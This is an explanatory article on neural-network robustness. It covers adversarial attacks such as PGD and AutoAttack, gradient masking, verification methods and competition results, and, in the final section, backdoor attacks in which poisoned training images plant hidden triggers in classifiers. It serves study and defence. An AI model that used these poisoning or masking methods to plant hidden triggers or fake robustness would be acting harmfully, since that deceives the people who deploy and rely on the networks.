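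The error-region definition best matches what people mean by a mistake, but it is hard to use. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, point out that researchers usually have no labels for altered inputs. They observe that checks at a single point normally use prediction change, which needs no true label, while accuracy under attack uses the corrupted-instance definition, which needs only the label already in the data set. Both substitutes rely on a radius small enough to preserve the true label, and the customary MNIST radius is too large for some digits.

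### Robust around a wrong answer

A network can be locally robust at an image that it misclassifies. If we reduce the radius in the example above to 0.04, the neighbourhood of 0.55 runs from 0.51 to 0.59. The classifier outputs 0 for every input in that range, so it is locally robust at 0.55, but the true label of all those inputs is 1. In the extreme case, a network that labels every image "cat" is locally robust at every image and every radius.

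One way to rule this out is to choose the required label independently of the network. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) defines a robustness property as a region and a class, and requires that class to have the highest score throughout the region. If the class is the true label of x0, the network must classify x0 correctly and give the same answer throughout the region. Robust accuracy and certified accuracy likewise count a test image only if the network classifies it correctly.

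A proof that a classifier is locally robust at x0 does not show that its label for x0 is correct. A network can also become easier to prove robust by becoming worse at telling inputs apart.

### Why no useful classifier is locally robust everywhere

No classifier that uses more than one label can be locally robust at every possible input if its input space is connected, meaning that it has no gaps. The input space of an image classifier is connected because it contains every list of pixel values between 0 and 1. We can blend any image into one with a different label in 32 equal steps. No pixel changes by more than 1 in total, so each step changes every pixel by at most 1/32, which is less than 8/255. The label must change in at least one step, and the images before and after that step are adversarial examples of each other.

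The argument assumes that the set of possible inputs is connected. If the inputs fell into separate groups more than r apart, a classifier could give each group its own label and be locally robust at every input. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* also describes an exception in which the network's scores for two classes tie throughout a strip between them, so that either label is allowed there. The 2024 paper calls this exception very artificial, and ordinary training does not produce such strips.

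Failures of local robustness are not always harmful. An image halfway between a cat and a dog may have no correct label, so it does not matter much where in the blend the label changes. The problem with ordinary networks is that very small changes to clear photographs also change the label.

Despite the impossibility result, a classifier can be locally robust at all the images that matter if they are far enough apart. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that if a classifier is locally robust at two points and labels them differently, the points must be more than 2r apart. Otherwise, their midpoint would lie within r of both and would need both labels. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) reports that the smallest L-infinity distance between an MNIST test image and its nearest neighbour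 is 0.33. At r = 0.1, the required separation is only 0.2, so these distances don't prevent a network from being correct and locally robust at every test image. At the customary r = 0.3, the required separation is 0.6, so whether a network can achieve this depends on how close digits of different classes are to each other.

### From listed points to a data set

In practice, researchers check local robustness at a list of points, usually test images, and each result applies only to the box around that point. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen note that results for a test set help designers compare networks but guarantee nothing about the neighbourhoods of other inputs. Checking more points doesn't help much, because the input space has too many dimensions for any practical number of small boxes to cover it.

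Averaging over the list gives a percentage, such as certified accuracy. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that every classifier is trivially robust at radius 0, so the percentage there is ordinary accuracy. As the radius grows, the share of images on which the classifier is both correct and locally robust can only stay the same or fall. If the test images are a random sample of those the classifier will be used on, this share also estimates the share for new images. With 1,000 test images and a result of 80%, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. The estimate can't be used to tell which new images the classifier will be robust on.

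The sample must exclude training images, because training can make a network robust around those images without making it equally robust around new ones. Wang, Webb and Rainforth cite a 2018 experiment on CIFAR-10 in which a network's accuracy under attack was 97% on its training images and 47% on test images.

Wang, Webb and Rainforth also object that the average hides how badly a network fails where it is not robust. Suppose a network that diagnoses disease from scans is locally robust on 80% of them, but random noise from the scanner often fools it on the other 20%. A hospital might be better off with a network that withstands 95% of random disturbances overall, even if it is locally robust on fewer scans. The researchers propose averaging the error over random perturbations as well as over images, as a complement to worst-case measures. This average makes sense for faulty equipment but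 works poorly for attackers, who don't choose their perturbations at random.

### Global robustness

Global robustness is meant to cover all inputs. No useful classifier can keep its label constant around every input, so every workable definition has to relax some part of this requirement. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) finds no agreed definition.

One approach limits how much the scores can change. Katz and colleagues require that whenever two inputs differ by at most δ in every coordinate, each output differs by at most ε. *REGLO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) requires much the same within a chosen region of inputs. A network can satisfy this and still assign different labels to different inputs, because its scores can shift gradually from favoring one class to favoring another.

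This requirement compares two outputs of the same network, so it does not fit the triple (N, X, Q) directly. Katz and colleagues solved this by placing two copies of the network side by side and treating them as one network. X is then the set of input pairs within δ of each other, and Q is the set of output pairs within ε of each other. The combined network has twice as many units and X is no longer a small box, so they could prove the property only for small networks.

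Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, define the property through the margin instead, because limiting how much the scores can change does not by itself preserve the label. Only inputs that the network assigns to a given class with a margin of at least δ must keep their label under the perturbation. (Here δ is a difference between scores, not a distance between inputs.) Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen then look for the smallest δ that meets this requirement. If no score can change by more than ε, any δ above 2ε meets it.

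For one MNIST network, researchers calculated the smallest margin at which blacking out a 3 × 3 square in the centre of an image could never change the network's classification from "2" to "3". Estimates based on sampled images put this margin at about a third of its true value. Someone relying on those estimates would have considered the network safe at margins where counterexamples still existed.

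Leino and colleagues give the classifier an extra label, ⊥, meaning no answer. They call a classifier globally robust at distance ε if any two inputs within ε of each other get the same label or at least one of them gets ⊥. Any classifier can be made to meet this definition by having it output ⊥ wherever it is not locally robust at radius ε/2. Two inputs that get different answers are then more than ε apart, by the midpoint argument above. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) describes a similar construction for arbitrary classifiers. In the one-number example, with ε = 0.1, the classifier would output 0 below 0.55, ⊥ from 0.55 up to 0.65, and 1 from there on. A classifier that always outputs ⊥ also meets the definition, so the definition is useful only together with a measure of how often the classifier answers correctly.

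A definition of robustness that exempts inputs near a decision boundary must specify which boundary it means. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) distinguishes the boundary between the classifier's labels from the boundary between the true labels. Exempting inputs near the true boundary excuses the classifier on ambiguous images. Exempting inputs near the classifier's own boundary can also excuse it on clear images, for which adversarial examples are most troubling. In the one-number example, the input 0.6 is well inside class 1 but lies exactly on the classifier's boundary. Declining to answer at least alerts the user to such an input, whereas a margin threshold only removes it from the guarantee. A threshold is therefore informative only if one also knows how many real images have margins above it.

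Global definitions usually also cover meaningless inputs. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's definition includes every possible image, even pure noise, so a network may need a higher threshold because of images that no camera would produce. Global robustness verifiers also can't handle networks as large as local verifiers can, so most published results on image classifiers still concern local robustness at a list of test images.

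## How can one tell whether a neighbourhood contains an adversarial example?

One adversarial example is enough to show that a network is not locally robust at x0. Anyone can check it by confirming that it lies in B(x0, r) and running the network on it. An attack searches for such an input but can miss one that exists, so a failed search does not prove robustness. Showing that the neighbourhood contains no adversarial example requires a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the margin is positive everywhere in the box. A sound verifier never proves a false property, but it may fail to prove a true one, for example because its calculations are too coarse.

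De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe a verifier as a function that returns 1 for a proof, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for an inconclusive result. A complete verifier never returns 0 if it has unlimited time. But its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so users set time limits, which leave some cases undecided.

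Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attack finds adversarial examples for 300 of these, a verifier proves local robustness for 450, and neither settles the other 150. Robust accuracy is 60% and certified accuracy is 45%. The share of images on which the network is both correct and locally robust is between these two figures. A stronger attack can lower the upper figure, and a better verifier can raise the lower one.

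Counting undecided cases as unsafe can be misleading. De Palma and colleagues use verifiers to find which input features a classification depends on. In their example, which has nine features from a breast-cancer data set, the standard algorithm marks three features as important. The verifier found a counterexample for only one of them and timed out on the other two, so those two may not affect the classification.

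### Gradient attacks

The fast gradient sign method takes one step from x0. It moves every pixel by the full radius in the direction that raises the loss:

x = clip(x0 + r · sign(∇ₓL(x0, y)))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and y is the correct label. The sign function turns each coordinate of the gradient into 1, −1 or 0, and clip keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. For a linear classifier with two classes, this step finds the worst image in the box. In a deep network the gradient varies across the box, so the best direction at x0 may be a poor one further out.

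Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes the gradient again after each one:

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + τ · sign(∇ₓL(x_t, y)))

The step size is τ. The projection Π moves any coordinate that has left the clipped box back to the nearest permitted value. With r = 8/255, τ = 2/255 and ten steps, a pixel can move 20/255 in total, enough to cross the full width of the box. A targeted attack uses the loss for the target label and subtracts the gradient term instead of adding it.

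PGD usually starts from a random point in the box, and a one-number example shows why. Let x lie in [−1, 1], with x0 = 0 and r = 1, and let the margin be

m(x) = 0.8 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The margin equals 0.8 − |x|, so every x with |x| > 0.8 is an adversarial example. Standard software sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0, so the gradient at x0 is 0 and the fast gradient sign method returns x0 itself. PGD started from x = 0.1 has a nonzero gradient and moves right until it reaches x = 1, where the margin is −0.2.

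PGD can give different results from different starting points, so a careful attacker restarts it many times and keeps any adversarial example it finds. To exclude images with adversarial examples that an attack could find, one group preparing test problems for verifiers ran PGD for 100 steps with 1,000 restarts per image, or up to 100,000 gradient computations for each image.

### Masked gradients and AutoAttack

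Some defences make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing any adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 can make a gradient attack fail without removing any adversarial examples, because it changes no labels. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become 2,000, 1,000 and 0. When cross-entropy converts these into probabilities, the second class gets about e^−1000, which a computer rounds to zero. The loss and its gradient are then exactly zero, so the fast gradient sign method leaves the image unchanged, and anyone who measured robustness with this attack alone would report a perfect defence.

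Other defences had the same effect in less obvious ways. If a defence rounds the pixels before they enter the network, the derivative is zero almost everywhere. If it transforms the image at random, the gradient from one run may not apply to the next. An attacker can get round the rounding by using a smooth substitute for it when computing the gradient, and can get round the random transformations by averaging the gradient over many of them. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on unreliable gradients like these. They broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

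If PGD gets weaker with more steps, or an attacker who can see the weights does worse than one who can't, that is a warning sign of masking. Another is a defence that still scores well when the radius is large enough to turn every image grey. A strong attack should succeed almost every time at that radius, so the attack used is probably failing.

AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks in the RobustBench ranking, combines four methods that tend to fail for different reasons. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a ratio of score differences, which stays the same if all the scores are multiplied by 1,000. The third method searches for the nearest point with a different label. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help the attack. It uses only the network's scores, so masking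 the gradient doesn't affect it.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Suppose one attack breaks 40 of 100 images and another breaks 30. Taken separately, they give robust accuracies of 60% and 70%. If only ten images are in both groups, the two attacks together break 60, and robust accuracy is 40%. AutoAttack's fixed settings also stop a defender from accidentally choosing a weak attack. But AutoAttack is still a search, and an attack designed for a particular defence may find adversarial examples that it misses.

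### Interval bounds and linear bounds

A verifier calculates a lower bound on the margin over the neighbourhood. If the bound is positive, the network is locally robust, but if it is negative, the true minimum may still be positive.

Interval bounds are the simplest method. The verifier starts with the lowest and highest value of each pixel and works through the network layer by layer. For a weighted sum, it gets the lowest value by combining positive weights with the lowest inputs and negative weights with the highest. A ReLU turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. This takes little more computation than running the network twice.

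Now raise the constant in the earlier example, so that the margin is

m(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for x in [−1, 1]

The true minimum is 0.5, at both ends of the range, so the property holds. Interval arithmetic bounds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) separately, each between 0 and 1. Subtracting both maximum values gives a lower bound of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which is too low to prove the property. The two ReLUs cannot both equal 1, since x would have to be 1 and −1 at once, but interval arithmetic ignores this dependence.

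Linear relaxation keeps part of this record. Suppose a ReLU receives a value z between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Its graph is flat up to zero and then rises, and two straight lines enclose it:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Any slope α from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line. In the example, l = −1 and u = 1 for both units, so the upper lines are

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

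The two right-hand sides sum to 1 for every x, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. This bound proves the property and happens to equal the true minimum.

DeepPoly and CROWN, developed independently, apply this idea to whole networks. They first write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's units. A unit with a negative weight lowers the margin most when its value is high, so they replace it with its upper line. They use the lower line for a unit with a positive weight. This gives a lower bound on the margin that is linear in the previous layer's units, and they repeat the step until the bound is a linear function of the pixels, w·x + b. Its minimum over the unclipped box is w·x0 + b − r‖w‖₁, by the same calculation as for a linear classifier.

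DeepPoly and CROWN set the slope α by a fixed rule. A later method, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to maximise the lower bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so the bound remains sound even if the optimisation stops early.

These methods lose precision at each ReLU whose input can be either positive or negative. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen note that this imprecision usually grows with network depth and radius, so verifiers that rely on such bounds alone fail more often on deep networks and large boxes.

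### Branch-and-bound

Branch-and-bound divides a problem that the bounds cannot settle into smaller ones. In the example, one can split the range of x at zero. On [0, 1], ReLU(−x) is always 0 and ReLU(x) is at most 1, so interval bounds give a lower bound of 1.5 − 1 − 0 = 0.5. The same holds on [−1, 0] with the two units swapped. This proves the property on both halves, and therefore on the whole range.

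Linear bounds sometimes need splitting too. Take the margin 0.2 + ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x), again for x in [−1, 1]. It equals 0.2 for negative x and 0.2 + x for positive x, so its minimum is 0.2. The lower line for ReLU(2x) is 2αx and the upper line for ReLU(x) is (x + 1)/2, which gives

m(x) ≥ −0.3 + (2α − 0.5)x

With α = 0 the bound is −0.8. The best choice, α = 0.25, raises it to −0.3, which is still negative. After a split at zero, each ReLU is either flat or rising throughout each half, so the linear bounds are exact and give 0.2.

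| Method | 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | 0.2 + ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Linear bounds, best slope | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Interval bounds after a split at zero | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| Linear bounds after a split at zero | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| True minimum | 0.5 | 0.2 |

De Palma and colleagues set out the general procedure. The verifier keeps a list of unresolved subproblems, which at first contains only the original one. It takes a subproblem from the list, looks for a counterexample, and stops if it finds one. Otherwise it calculates a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, that subproblem is finished. If not, the verifier splits the subproblem in two and adds both halves to the list. When the list is empty, the verifier has proved the property.

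Verifiers commonly split either the range of an input or a ReLU unit. Splitting an input's range, as in the examples above, suits networks with few inputs, such as the five-input ACAS Xu networks. For images, verifiers more often split a ReLU unit, treating positive and negative inputs to the unit as separate subproblems. Units whose input cannot change sign anywhere in the box need no splitting. If k units can change sign, there are up to 2^k combinations, which is more than a billion for 30 units. Good bounds let the verifier settle many combinations together.

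### Why exact verification is hard

Katz and colleagues, who developed Reluplex, proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks exactly is NP-hard. A fast method that worked for every ReLU network could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly, where NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

One can show this by turning 3-SAT, a hard problem, into a question about local robustness. A 3-SAT formula contains clauses such as "x1 or not x2 or x3", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The inputs then form a box with centre 0.5 and radius 0.5 in every coordinate.

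For the clause above, let t = x1 + (1 − x2) + x3. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, t counts how many parts of the clause are true, so ReLU(1 − t) is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Inputs between 0 and 1 need a penalty, ReLU(x_j) − ReLU(2x_j − 1), which is 0 when x_j is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

The network's margin is the sum of these terms over all clauses and variables. The sum is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the inputs are all 0 or 1 and satisfy the formula. At the centre of the box, each variable contributes 0.5 and the clauses contribute nothing, so the margin is positive. A margin of zero is a tie, which counts as a failure of local robustness. The network is therefore locally robust at the centre exactly when no choice of values satisfies the formula. For v variables and c clauses, the network needs only one hidden layer of c + 2v units, so translating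 the formula into a network is quick.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test problems built in nearly the same way from 50 formulas that have a solution and 50 that don't. Four verifiers answered all 100 correctly, although some formulas had up to 100 variables. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many individual problems are much easier.

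The difficulty also depends on how the network represents its function. Another set of problems in the competition includes networks rewritten by a program called Relusplitter. They compute the same function as the originals, but more of their ReLUs have inputs that can change sign within the box, so the same property takes more work to prove.

### What verifiers can solve

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run verifiers on hardware of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound, won in 2025 and 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that it solved 2,575 instances in the 2025 main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances (94%),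 with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The main track grew from 16 sets of problems to 24, so the higher total doesn't measure progress.

Progress is easier to see on the ACAS Xu networks. When Katz and colleagues first verified them, some properties took days and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 instances, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in 2026, ran PGD and then tried CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, without branching. It solved 1,551 instances (46%), finding 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Branch-and-bound therefore seems to matter much more for proving robustness than for refuting it. The second-placed verifier, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 instances. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

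The winner's results varied widely between the sets of image-classification problems:

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | Local robustness, r = 1/255 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| Three binarised traffic-sign networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Local robustness, r from 1 to 15 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
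| Two residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Local robustness | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| One residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | Local robustness | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and the whole image | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

(The traffic-sign radii are apparently on the 0 to 255 scale.)

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every VGG-16 instance, but there were only 18, and some allowed only one pixel to change. The transformers are tiny by current standards, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs.

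The shares of problems solved also don't represent typical test images, because the people who prepared the transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet problems removed images that simple linear bounds could verify. For the transformers, they also removed images for which PGD found an adversarial example.

Ladner and colleagues also report results for complete test sets, on six networks trained to be easy to verify. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images per network, and 5% of the 60,000 runs timed out. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

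| Network | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |
| CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 35.9% |

The last column adds the timeouts to certified accuracy, as if every undecided image were robust. At 2/255, the standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide network's, but the wide network could still be more robust because so many of its images remain undecided. Certified accuracy depends on both how robust a network is and how easily a verifier can prove it, so a difference between two networks can reflect either.

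Nobody knows the right answer to most of the competition's instances. When two verifiers disagree, the organisers accept the counterexample if it is valid, so a false proof can go unnoticed if no entrant finds a counterexample. One verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, 77 more than the winner. This result calls for caution because removing the images with known adversarial examples also removed most of the cases that could expose a false proof. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other problems.

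SoundnessBench, another set of problems in the competition, tests for false proofs directly. Its designers hid counterexamples where PGD has trouble finding them. SuperSimple, which depends on PGD, found no counterexamples in the 60 instances, while α,β-CROWN found 45. A sound method can still give wrong answers if its implementation has bugs, and α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer on SoundnessBench, its only one in the main track.

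### How much certified accuracy depends on the training seed

A number called the seed fixes the random choices made in training a network, such as its initial weights and the order of the images. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds, and stopped each one when its test accuracy reached 99.4%. They did the same with photographs of the surface of Mars, which the networks had to classify as showing frost or not, and stopped at 84%. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images for each network, allowing five minutes per image.

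The MNIST networks had almost the same ordinary accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Their certified results differed enormously:

| Data set | Radius | Mean share verified | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 |
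| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 |

If the 100 results for a network were independent chance events, the standard deviation could not exceed 5 points. The MNIST figures are far above 5, so some seeds must produce networks that are easier to verify on nearly every digit. For most radii, the Mars figures are only slightly above 5.

Le and Cao also split the 100 images into halves and checked whether networks that did well on one half did well on the other. The correlation was at least 0.966 at every radius for MNIST, but ranged from 0.311 to 0.834 for Mars. With only ten networks, the true value behind the 0.311 estimate could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8.

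They compared these standard deviations with the gains claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals. The largest gain was 9.85 points, well below the 28.9 points for MNIST. They concluded that many published improvements may be no larger than the effect of the seed.

The comparison is imperfect because Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, whereas papers on certified robustness usually train networks specifically to be robust, which may reduce the variation. Their MNIST radii are also far below the customary 0.3, and they chose radii at which the share of verified images was falling steeply, where small differences between networks have the largest effect. Timeouts count as failures, so part of the variation may come from differences in how easy the networks are to verify. The study still shows that a result from one seed is weak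 evidence for a training method, at least until someone measures the variation for that method.

Variation between training seeds doesn't weaken a proof about a particular network. Someone who needs one robust network could train ten with different seeds and keep the best. Le and Cao object that this treats the seed as a setting to tune on the test data. The usual remedy is to choose the network on one set of images and report its certified accuracy on another. Their MNIST correlations suggest that the chosen network would keep its advantage on the second set, though for Mars it might not.

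### What a certificate covers

A certificate of local robustness applies to one network, one centre x0 and one radius r. It covers every input inside the box, so if x1 lies at L-infinity distance d from x0, and d is less than r, the network is also locally robust at x1 with radius r − d. Any change to the weights, including a repair, produces a different network that needs a new proof.

A certificate also depends on the arithmetic the verifier assumes. Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 1 + 10⁻⁸ rounds to 1, so if the top two scores are 1 + 10⁻⁸ and 1, the exact margin is positive but the computed scores are tied. The order in which a processor adds numbers can also change the rounding, so the same network may give slightly different scores on different machines.

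Kaulen and colleagues ran into this problem in 2025, when some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to one millionth. With the tolerance, 433 claimed proofs changed from correct to incorrect. SobolBox, which estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples and so isn't sound, produced 382 of them, and four other verifiers produced the remaining 51. Those 51 may have been right about the exact property, because the tolerance changes the property being checked.

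For 2026, the organisers required a counterexample to lie exactly within the permitted inputs. If its output fell short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the verifier still earned the points, but the counterexample could not overturn another verifier's proof. The organisers ran the check with fixed software, so the result is repeatable but does not show what the network would do on other hardware. A verifier can account for rounding by widening its bounds, and the developers of PyRAT, which came third, say it does this on an ordinary processor. Le and Cao cite a 2025 set of test problems aimed at rounding errors, on which 3% of the verifiers' answers were wrong.

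## How does a backdoor trigger differ from an adversarial perturbation?

A proof of local robustness covers every small change to one image, whereas a backdoor trigger is one change, small or large, that produces the attacker's label on almost any image because someone has made the network respond to it.

### Defining a backdoor

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, describe a backdoor by a target label t and a function T that applies the trigger to an image. For example, T might paint a small square in one corner. The attack success rate is the probability that the network gives the target label to a triggered test image whose correct label y is something else:

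attack success rate = Pr[ C_N(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

The attacker wants this rate to be high without lowering clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test images that the network classifies correctly. A user who saw clean accuracy fall might reject the network.

Excluding images that already belong to the target class (the condition y ≠ t) matters when there are few classes. With ten equally common classes, a trigger that did nothing would appear to work on about 10% of images, because those images already belong to the target class. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, count every triggered image, but their network distinguishes 1,283 people, so including the target class changes the result by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

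A high attack success rate does not show that anyone planted the behaviour. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, therefore compare the network N with H, the network that honest training would have produced. On every input x that contains the trigger, they require

C_N(x) ≠ C_H(x)

A network without a backdoor may also misread a road sign with a sticker on it. Comparing a network with a backdoor-free counterpart excludes such errors, but users rarely have one.

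Some backdoors have no single target label, and some work without anyone applying a function T to the input. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020), the attacker's label may depend on the input, and the trigger may already be present in ordinary inputs. One backdoor in the paper makes a network classify every film review containing a certain name as positive, so a reviewer who mentions that name activates the backdoor without knowing it exists.

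### BadNets

Gu and colleagues considered a user who pays someone else to train a network or downloads a trained one. The user chooses the architecture and checks the accuracy on images the trainer has never seen. The trainer can do anything else, including adding images to the training set.

They began with an MNIST digit classifier with 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in all the original images. They copied randomly chosen training images, added the pixel, gave the copies the labels they wanted, and retrained the network. They did this for all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered digits.

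In another version, the trigger made the network add one to every digit, so that it classified a 3 as a 4. This worked on more than 99% of triggered images. The error rate on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the network without the backdoor. The attack still worked when triggered images made up only 10% of the training set. Turner and colleagues later repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 with about 75 poisoned images out of 50,000.

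A linear classifier shows why tests on clean images miss such a backdoor. In the earlier 784-pixel example, each weight is 0.02 or −0.02 and a clean digit scores 1. The corner pixel is 0 in every clean image, so an attacker can change its weight to −5 without affecting any clean image's score or the classifier's clean accuracy. Turning the pixel white then lowers the score from 1 to −4 and flips the label.

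Gu and colleagues found something similar in their deep networks, where the digit classifiers had learned first-layer filters that detected the trigger. Three groups of units near the end of a traffic-sign network responded only when the trigger was present.

The traffic-sign networks classified signs as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The networks labelled between 90.3% and 94.2% of triggered stop signs as speed limits. Their average clean accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. But with the bomb trigger, clean accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a user might notice by checking each class separately. The attack also worked on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note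 on it.

They also trained a network to give triggered signs a random wrong label. The yellow square reduced this network's accuracy from 86.4% to 1.3%. It reduced the accuracy of the network without a backdoor only from 90.0% to 82.0%, so the backdoor caused most of the backdoored network's errors on triggered signs.

### Other kinds of trigger

Many triggers fit one formula, which Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) use in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*:

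T(x) = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ k

Here k is a pattern, m is a mask that sets the pattern's opacity at each pixel, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. For a patch, the mask is 1 in a small region and 0 elsewhere. For a blended trigger, the mask is α at every pixel, so the pattern faintly covers the whole image.

Chen and colleagues blended a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise into photographs of faces. Adding 115 such photographs to a training set of about 600,000 gave an attack success rate above 80%. They also used pictures of glasses as patches, and 57 photographs with purple sunglasses were enough for a rate above 90%. The attacker could add the sunglasses to the poisoned photographs at only 20% opacity, so that people would hardly notice them, and then use full opacity to trigger the backdoor.

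Attackers can also hide the poisoning by leaving the labels correct. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) distinguishes dirty-label attacks, which put the trigger on images of other classes and relabel them as the target, from clean-label attacks, which put it on images that already belong to the target class. Wrong labels are easy to find. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used its loss to rank a training set containing 100 poisoned images. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 with the highest loss.

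Adding a trigger to correctly labelled images barely works, because a network that can already recognise a bird can classify the image without learning the trigger. When Turner and colleagues put the trigger on a quarter of the target class's images, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. They then used PGD on a separate network to make the images harder to recognise before adding the trigger. With 75 of these images, the rate exceeded 50% for half of the classes. The attack needed the adversarial perturbations only to plant the backdoor, which the trigger alone could then activate.

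Input-dependent triggers vary from image to image. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) train a generator that produces a different pattern for each image, and train the network not to respond when one image's pattern appears on another. This makes the backdoor harder to find, because many defences look for one pattern that works on every image. *Neural Architectural Backdoors* (2022) uses input-dependent triggers for the same reason. Other triggers bend the image slightly or apply a colour filter, so they have no separate pattern.

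### Five differences

| | Adversarial perturbation | Backdoor trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Who alters the network? | Nobody | Someone with access to the training data, the code or the weights |
| Where does the weakness come from? | Ordinary training | The attacker |
| Is the change reusable? | Usually not, because the attacker computes it for one image | Usually, because the attacker fixes T in advance |
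| Is its size bounded? | Yes, by a stated norm and radius | Not by definition |
| What does the defender know? | The full set of permitted changes | Usually neither T nor t, nor whether a backdoor exists |

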